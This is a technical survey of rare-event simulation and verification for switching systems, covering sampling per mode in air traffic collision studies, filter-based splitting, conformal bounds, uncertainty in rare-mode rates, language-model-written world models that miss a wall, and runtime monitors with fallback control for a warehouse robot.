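The interacting particle system, which repeatedly copies promising runs, loses rare modes. *Rare event estimation for a large scale stochastic hybrid system* (Blom, Bakker and Krystul, 2009) explains that this happens because copying favours runs in common modes and because switches between modes can be so rare that no run makes one. *Sequential Monte Carlo Simulation of Rare Event Probability in Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Krystul and Blom, 2005) had already adapted the method to systems that seldom switch modes. A later version, called *sampling per mode*, keeps a fixed number of runs in every mode it has visited and gives each run a weight.

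Suppose the tester starts with 1,000 normal and 1,000 degraded runs, and 100 of the normal runs and 900 of the degraded runs reach the next level. Together, the degraded runs have less than a thousandth of the total weight. If the algorithm filled 2,000 places in proportion to weight, only about two would go to degraded runs. Sampling per mode instead fills 1,000 places from each mode and adjusts the weights to keep each mode's total the same.

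*Sampling per mode for rare event simulation in switching diffusions* (Le Gland, Lezaud and Krystul, 2012) proves that the estimate approaches the true probability as the number of runs grows. It also proves that the distribution of the estimate's error approaches a bell curve, which allows the usual kind of confidence interval for large samples.

A fixed number of runs per mode is impossible when there are too many modes. The air traffic model used by Blom and colleagues has about 10²⁵ combinations of modes for two aircraft, as many as 83 independent on-off switches would produce. They therefore combined the modes into four groups, according to whether the global communication system was working and whether the decision-making loop of one aircraft was working. Their algorithm goes like this:

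1. Start 5,000 runs in each group, with weights that add up to the group's true probability.
2. In every simulated second, let each run move to any other group with probability 0.001. Correct its weight for the difference from the true switching probability.
3. Draw the detailed mode from those in the new group, then simulate the aircraft's motion.
4. When runs reach the next level, refill each group with 5,000 copies and adjust the weights. Repeat from step 2 until the last level.

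The groups have to separate rare, dangerous modes from common ones, because the algorithm samples the detailed modes within each group at their natural frequencies. It can still miss a dangerous mode that is rare within its group.

### Two aircraft flying head-on

Blom and colleagues tested the algorithm on two aircraft that start 250 kilometres apart at the same height and fly towards each other at 240 metres per second. The pilots keep the aircraft apart using an onboard system, without air traffic control. The eight levels range from a conflict predicted several minutes ahead to a collision.

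In the 2009 tests, ten repetitions gave an average collision probability of 1.91 in 10 million, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 750 million runs for the same precision, compared with 20,000 at each of the eight levels. The ordinary particle method typically had no runs left from the fourth level onwards.

The method also shows which modes the risk comes from. Blom and colleagues published this breakdown in 2007 for a version of the test with slightly different levels:

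| Global communication | Decision-making loop | Share of collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 0.5% |
| Working | Failed | 1.1% |
| Failed | Working | 98.4% |
| Failed | Failed | 0.002% |

The collision probability fell by a factor of 100 when the systems that help pilots keep their distance were made 100 times as reliable. A developer could therefore reduce the risk far more by improving the equipment than by changing how the aircraft manoeuvre when everything works.

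The agreement between repetitions is less reassuring than it looks. The probability of reaching the second level was about 6 in 10,000 in one of the five repetitions that the 2009 report lists in detail, and about 6 in a million in the other four. The final estimates were still similar because the outlying repetition had a much lower success rate at the next level. In that repetition, a few runs with large weights probably reached the second level and rarely got further. They hardly affected the collision probability, but the other four repetitions had missed them.

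Keeping runs in every mode does not help if all the copies then do the same thing, as in the dam example. Chraibi and colleagues developed a version of the particle method that prevents copies from repeating the same path. They proved that its variance is always lower than the original method's, and a small simulation with two components confirmed this. The proof does not show that the new version is better than plain Monte Carlo.

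### Carrying the mode as a probability

In each simulated run, Goswami and Le Gland track the continuous state and the probability of each mode given the trajectory so far, instead of drawing a mode. These probabilities form the *Wonham filter*, and replacing a random quantity with its probabilities in this way is called *marginalisation*.

Consider two modes with no recovery from the degraded one. Let x be the robot's position, q the probability that it is in the degraded mode, and λ the failure rate. The robot drifts at speed b_N in the normal mode and b_D in the degraded mode, and random noise dW disturbs its motion. The simulation follows two equations:

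dx = [(1 − q) b_N + q b_D] dt + dW

dq = λ(1 − q) dt + q(1 − q)(b_D − b_N) dW

The robot moves at the average of the two speeds, weighted by the mode probabilities. The probability q rises slowly because localisation may fail at any time. It also changes with the motion, rising whenever the robot moves more like a degraded robot than expected.

Suppose q starts at 1 in 10,000. A normal robot has no drift, a degraded one drifts towards an obstacle at 1 unit per second, and the noise has a variance of 1 per second in both modes. If the robot moves 2 units towards the obstacle in one second, that movement is about 4.5 times as likely in the degraded mode, so q rises to 0.00045. After five seconds at the same pace, q is about 0.15. This gradual rise in q replaces the sudden switch between modes, so splitting can follow it. A run that gets closer to the obstacle has a higher q, which its copies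 inherit.

Goswami and Le Gland compare this with a splitting method that is identical except that it draws the modes. They prove that, for large numbers of runs, the variance with the filter is never higher. With N runs per level, the squared relative error in both methods is approximately 1/N times the sum over all levels of

(1/p_k − 1) + (1/p_k) × Var(h_k)/(average of h_k)²

Here p_k is the probability of reaching level k from the previous level, and h_k is a run's chance of eventually reaching the critical region once it has reached level k. Only the variance of h_k differs between the methods. When the simulation draws the mode, h_k varies partly because trajectories differ and partly because runs with the same trajectory can be in different modes. The filter removes the second source by averaging over the modes.

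Suppose that 1 per cent of the runs at some level are degraded and have a 0.5 chance of a violation, and the rest have a 0.001 chance. If the trajectories of the two groups look alike, then with the filter every run has the same chance, about 0.006. With p_k = 0.1 and 1,000 runs, this level adds a relative error of 9 per cent with the filter and 83 per cent without it. If the trajectories fully reveal the mode, the filter gives no advantage.

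The paper contains no numerical tests, and Goswami and Le Gland note that the filter takes extra computation, which may outweigh the lower variance. Their method also needs equations for the drift and the switching rates in every mode, so a black-box simulator is not enough. Their model has the same noise in all modes. If the degraded mode were noisier, a continuously recorded trajectory would reveal the mode immediately, leaving nothing to average over. The list also needs an entry for every mode, so the air traffic model would have to be simplified first.

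### A separate bound on the margin

The 1,000 degraded runs can also give a conformal bound on the robustness margin. With δ = 0.05, the bound is the 50th smallest of their margins. If the margins follow the bell curve assumed earlier, the bound is about −0.29 metres, compared with 0.79 metres for normal runs. An operator who sees both bounds knows that a robot with degraded localisation should slow down or stop.

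Cairoli and colleagues predict an interval of margins for each type of path and calibrate the intervals in a similar way. For each type, they measure how far the true margins in the calibration data fall outside the predicted intervals, then widen or narrow all intervals of that type by the amount needed to cover 90 per cent of the margins. Even if it is unknown which type of path the vehicle will take, its intervals together contain the margin with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

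The test used a simulated car that could turn left, turn right or go straight at a crossroads. The table compares the average width of a single interval with the combined width of the separate ones.

| Requirement | Single interval | Separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Do not turn right | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Keep a safe distance from another car | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| Both, and keep a safe distance from a pedestrian | 15.0 | 8.5 |

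Separate intervals are much narrower when the requirement clearly divides the paths into safe and unsafe ones, as the ban on right turns does. Separating the paths helped little for the requirement to keep a safe distance from the other car, because all three paths met it. One of the three intervals for that requirement also covered only 86.6 per cent of the margins.

The guarantee applies to the modes as the program labels them. Cairoli and colleagues warn that coverage can miss the target if the labels come from a learned classifier that sometimes gets them wrong. For a rare mode, even a small error rate can cause this. Suppose a classifier recognises every degraded run in the hall but also labels 1 in 100 normal runs as degraded. In a sample of ordinary crossings, only about 1 per cent of the runs labelled "degraded" would really be degraded. A 95 per cent bound calibrated on that group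 could fail for every run that really is degraded.

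## Missing modes, wrong switching rates and monitoring in operation

Estimating each mode separately assumes that the visit probabilities are known, but no simulator can produce them. The probability that localisation is degraded has to come from bench tests or logs of real crossings, which contain the fewest examples of rare modes. The model's other assumptions about a rare mode, such as how fast the position error grows, have to come from the same limited data.

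### Four degraded runs in 40,000

Suppose the operator has logged 40,000 real crossings, and localisation was degraded in four of them. The estimated rate is 1 in 10,000, the same as in the simplest model of the hall, but the 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson interval goes from 2.7 to 26 in 100,000. Even if the violation probabilities within both modes are right, the overall violation probability could be anywhere from 0.6 to 5.2 in 100,000. An operator with a limit of 3 in 100,000 can't tell whether the robot meets it.

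More simulation would narrow the estimate of the violation probability within the degraded mode, but not the ninefold uncertainty about how often that mode occurs. With 1,000 simulated degraded runs, the interval for the violation probability is about 0.18 to 0.23, and with a million it would be 0.199 to 0.201. Importance sampling can't remove the uncertainty about the mode's frequency either. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) points out that using importance sampling to learn about rare events requires a modified simulation in which those events have a known, higher likelihood. A log of past crossings can't be modified in this way.

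Only more logged crossings narrow the interval. A relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 degraded runs, which would take about a million crossings to observe. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each make 500 crossings a day would log that many in two days, while a single robot would take five and a half years. The interval also assumes that crossings are independent, so if the four degraded runs shared a cause, the true uncertainty is far more than ninefold.

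An analyst can carry this uncertainty through the whole calculation. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes a standard technique for Markov decision processes, models in which each action leads to the next state with some probability. The analyst replaces every transition probability with a confidence interval and calculates the worst case. For all the intervals to be right at once with confidence 1 − δ, δ has to be divided among them. In a model with nine transitions and δ = 0.05, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.4 per cent, and the interval for the degraded mode widens to between 1.4 and 34 in 100,000.

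### Conditions missing from the log

These intervals cover only the transitions in the model. In 1953, I. J. Good published a way to estimate the total probability of the categories missing from a sample. The estimate is the number of categories that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the estimate to machine learning systems and extends it to operating states that appear in the data, but too rarely to support a reliable prediction.

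Suppose the operator sorts the 40,000 crossings by localisation mode, floor surface, lighting and crowding, and 12 combinations appear only once. The estimated probability that the next crossing has a combination not yet in the log is 12/40,000, or 3 in 10,000. If a fifth of such crossings violated the requirement, they would add 6 in 100,000 to the violation probability, nearly three times the present estimate of the total. The result depends on how the operator sorts the crossings. For example, if the log doesn't record whether the floor is wet, the operator can't separate crossings on wet floors from those on dry floors.

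Developers of driverless cars have the same problem. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), practitioners at a carmaker proposed 12 open questions about testing, and five practitioners rated how important each one was. One of the two top-rated questions, at 4.4 out of 5, was how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end driving system is complete. How to check that a simulator is realistic scored 4.2. A quick literature search found 16 relevant studies on methods for testing end-to-end systems, all of which generate critical scenarios, but only one on completeness.

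*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) likewise treats the distribution of operating scenarios as an open problem, and argues that any estimate of the remaining risk must account for unrealistic simulation. Some verification methods do not address these issues. For example, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, check recorded runs of black-box robots against STL requirements, and state that they do not address coverage or rare events.

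### A planner and a missing wall

Aguilar Martín (2026) measured what happens when an agent plans with a model that lacks a mode in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*. The model is a *world model*, here a program that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A language model writes the program, and the developer accepts it if it reproduces every transition in a sample of random runs.

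If a share r of random runs enters a mode, a sample of N independent runs misses it with probability

(1 − r)^N

When that happens, a correct program and one that lacks the mode make identical predictions for every transition in the sample, so a stricter tolerance can't distinguish them.

The simplest test system is a cart on a track with a small reward to the left and a larger one far to the right. A wall blocks the way to the larger reward. With the wall in one position, about 1 per cent of random runs touched it. The formula predicts that 66 per cent of samples of 40 runs miss the wall, and 67 per cent of 300 test samples did.

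The planner tries many sequences of actions in the world model, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again. If the model has no wall, the best sequence always leads to the larger reward. The planner therefore drove the cart into the wall and kept pushing until the end of the run. Its average return was 0.02, compared with 17.77 for a planner that had the correct model and went left.

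Random driving hit the wall in about one of 90 runs, but the planner hit it in every run. A visit probability measured under one way of driving can therefore be badly wrong under another. Suppose the robot's model of the hall includes a narrow aisle as a shortcut but omits that laser matching fails there. The planner would take the aisle on every crossing, even though random test routes might seldom enter it.

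The effect also depends on the planner. A second planner lost almost nothing because its search seldom reached the region beyond the wall. This planner had no information about the wall, and Aguilar Martín notes that such a limited search can also miss a real reward.

### What the language models could repair

In the next experiment, GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it wrote the cart's world model from a description that didn't mention the wall. When the sample of 40 runs also contained no contact with the wall, every program omitted the wall but still passed the test, and the planner got stuck against it.

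When the sample did contain contacts, the language models usually produced the correct rule. Aguilar Martín counts 105 exact programs in 111 attempts for the cart and a pendulum with a hard stop. The acceptance test rejected two of the other six. The remaining four had the correct stop but also an invented one in a region their samples never reached. The 111 attempts used only 36 different streams of random numbers, so they provide less evidence than 111 independent trials would.

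The results were very different for a vehicle that moves on a plane and gets stuck when it enters a certain region. In 156 attempts, no program contained the correct rule for the region. Some of these used a square region instead of a circular one, and some gave the language model extra guidance and three times the budget. The programs most often replaced the region with a straight boundary.

Missing evidence does not fully explain this. A simple least-squares fit found the centre and radius of the circle, to within a tenth of the radius, in 12 of 20 samples. GPT-5.4 found them in none of the 20, even when the prompt specified that the region was a circle. When the prompt also gave the location, the model found the exact radius every time.

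Testing each program on a new sample helps somewhat. Of 650 programs that had reproduced their own sample perfectly, 40 failed on a new sample of the same size. But a mode is just as likely to be missing from two samples of 40 runs as from one sample of 80.

Some of these results also apply to larger agents. The formula (1 − r)^N holds for any system with independent runs. Even a very capable language model cannot learn a mode from a sample that doesn't contain it, although it might guess the mode from general knowledge or read about it in a specification. The other results are less general, because Aguilar Martín designed the systems to show the effect, with a tempting reward behind the obstacle and no randomness in the motion, and tested each planner in one configuration. The experiments show that a planner *can* make a rare mode occur on every run, but they don't measure how often this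 happens with commercial robots. The repair rates are for particular language models and prompts, and newer models may do better with the circle.

### When operation differs from calibration

A statistical guarantee can allow for differences between simulation and operation if their size has a known limit. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) assumes a known limit ε on the distance between the distributions of runs in simulation and in operation. The experiments use the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If an event has a probability of at most δ − ε in simulation, its probability in operation is at most δ. The method therefore applies conformal prediction with a permitted failure probability of roughly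 δ − ε instead of δ.

They tested this on a simulated swarm of five drones among 14 obstacles. One drone had to stay clear of the obstacles and the ground, and reach a goal area within 120 time steps. After 50 steps, a neural network predicted the rest of the flight, and the method calculated a lower bound on the robustness margin. The drones had a reference speed of 6 in the calibration runs and 5.9 in the test runs.

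The researchers used 500 calibration runs, a target coverage of 80 per cent and an ε of 0.172. By their formula, the ordinary method uses the 401st smallest prediction error as its allowance, and the robust method uses the 487th. Over 50 repetitions, the robust method's coverage was centred above the target, while the ordinary method did not allow for the change in speed. However, the robust method also lowered the predicted margin, so it would classify fewer flights as safe.

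Zhao and colleagues estimated ε from recorded runs at both speeds, including 500 at the new one. A tester with that many runs from the new conditions could calibrate on them directly. They made the estimate to validate the method, and say that in practice ε is often unknown and the user chooses it. The guarantee then depends on how well the user chooses.

The bound becomes useless once the assumed distance ε reaches the violation probability δ, because the allowance for failures is then zero. Certifying a violation probability of 2 in 100,000 would therefore require an assumed distance smaller than 2 in 100,000.

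Risk can also increase greatly when the distance between the old and new distributions is small. Suppose the robot moves to another hall, where localisation is degraded in 1 run in 100. The distance is at most 0.01, so a bound with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01 remains valid. But the violation probability rises from 2.1 to about 200 in 100,000, and every degraded run may fall below the bound.

If localisation is degraded in 30 per cent of runs, the distance can be nearly 0.3. A bound that assumes 0.172 is then no longer guaranteed, but the calculation can't show this because it uses only the calibration runs and the assumed ε. For a mode missing from calibration, the distance is at least the mode's probability in operation. Setting ε to 0.05 therefore assumes that all missing modes together occur in at most 5 per cent of runs, and the operator doesn't know whether that is true.

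A different approach is to reweight the calibration runs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, use limited data from operation to estimate how much more or less likely each calibration run has become, and weight it accordingly. This avoids choosing a distance, but reweighting cannot correct for a mode that has no calibration runs.

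### What a monitor can detect

Once the robot is in operation, a monitor can detect danger directly. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes one that predicts a range of possible trajectories, computes the lowest margin among them, and triggers a safety override if this margin is negative. The monitor widens the range to allow for moderate changes in conditions. It can give useful warning when danger builds up over several seconds, as when the robot drifts towards a pillar.

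A monitor can't predict a sudden equipment failure, and it may not detect a loss of localisation afterwards if it relies on the estimated position. It needs a separate signal, such as the quality of the laser match or a disagreement between the laser and the wheel counter.

A disagreement between predicted and actual motion can also reveal a mode that the model lacks. Aguilar Martín tested a planner that marks the places where the world model has been wrong and then avoids them. On the cart and the pendulum, the planner needed only one contact with the obstacle. With the circular regions, it remained stuck in 7 of 20 runs at the most difficult setting. Learning from a contact is acceptable for the cart, but any contact by the robot in the hall is a violation.

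### Updating the rate from the log

A monitor that records every entry into the degraded mode also improves the estimate of its rate. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, use this formula for events that occur regularly:

new rate = (t₀λ₀ + n)/(t₀ + t)

Here λ₀ is the earlier estimate, t₀ is the amount of operation it counts for, and n is the number of events in a further period t. For the hall, we can count runs instead of time. The earlier log gives a rate of 1 in 10,000 and counts for 40,000 runs. If the next 60,000 runs include 12 degraded ones, the new rate is (4 + 12)/100,000, or 16 in 100,000. The estimated violation probability rises from 2.1 to 3.3 in 100,000.

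The formula assumes that the rate is constant. In this example, the mode was twice as common in the later runs, which is weak evidence of a change. With a constant rate, at least 12 of the 16 degraded runs would fall in the later period about one time in six. If conditions have become worse, the older runs make the estimate too low, and the operator should give them less weight. The estimate also roughly doubles if the monitor wrongly records one normal run in 10,000 as degraded, and a longer log does not correct this.

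If an event has never happened, the estimate of its rate depends heavily on prior beliefs. Zhao and colleagues ask engineers for only a partial belief, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000", and calculate the lowest and highest expected rates consistent with that belief and the data. After 40,000 runs without the event, the expected rate in this example is between 0 and 1.1 in 100,000. If the engineer is only 50 per cent sure, the upper end is 1.7 in 100,000. The researchers use these ranges in a Markov model to get a range for the probability of mission success, and demonstrate this on an underwater robot that inspects and repairs infrastructure.

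### A warning needs a reachable fallback

Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 3 metres to stop. If the alarm sounds when the pillar is 2 metres ahead, the robot will hit it. The planner therefore has to slow the robot near obstacles before anything goes wrong. At half a metre per second, the robot can stop within 40 centimetres.

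In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) build this requirement into the controller. Their example is a delivery drone that uses a neural network to detect obstacles. If the network becomes unreliable, landing immediately might put the drone in a tree or on a road. They define a *recovery set* of states where the drone can stay safe without the network, such as standing still in an empty field. At every step, the controller plans the normal route together with a fallback route into the recovery set, and makes only moves that keep a fallback available. The fallback uses only measurements that remain reliable when the network fails.

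The designer must decide how large a perception error the controller should tolerate before the fallback starts. A higher tolerance makes the robot more cautious all the time, while a lower one makes it abandon its task more often. In a simulation of an aircraft steering along a runway by camera, rain began after 20 seconds and the position estimates immediately worsened. Without a fallback, the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs. Sinha and colleagues report that their framework kept it safe with few false alarms, and that calibrating the monitor took far fewer examples than training the network.

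The calibration needs examples of the perception failing. For the hall, an engineer could create them by covering the laser, which is much faster than waiting for a failure that occurs in one crossing in 10,000. This would not help with a failure that nobody has thought of. A fallback that relies on the same faulty model as the planner would not help either because, as Aguilar Martín points out, a safety filter built on a model with a missing mode also fails to account for that mode.

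The benefit of a monitor depends as much on the fallback as on the warning. If the monitor detects 90 per cent of localisation failures in time and the fallback then works in 95 per cent of cases, the robot's violation probability drops from 2.1 to about 0.4 in 100,000. If a safe stopping place is within reach only half the time, the same monitor reduces the probability only to 1.2 in 100,000.
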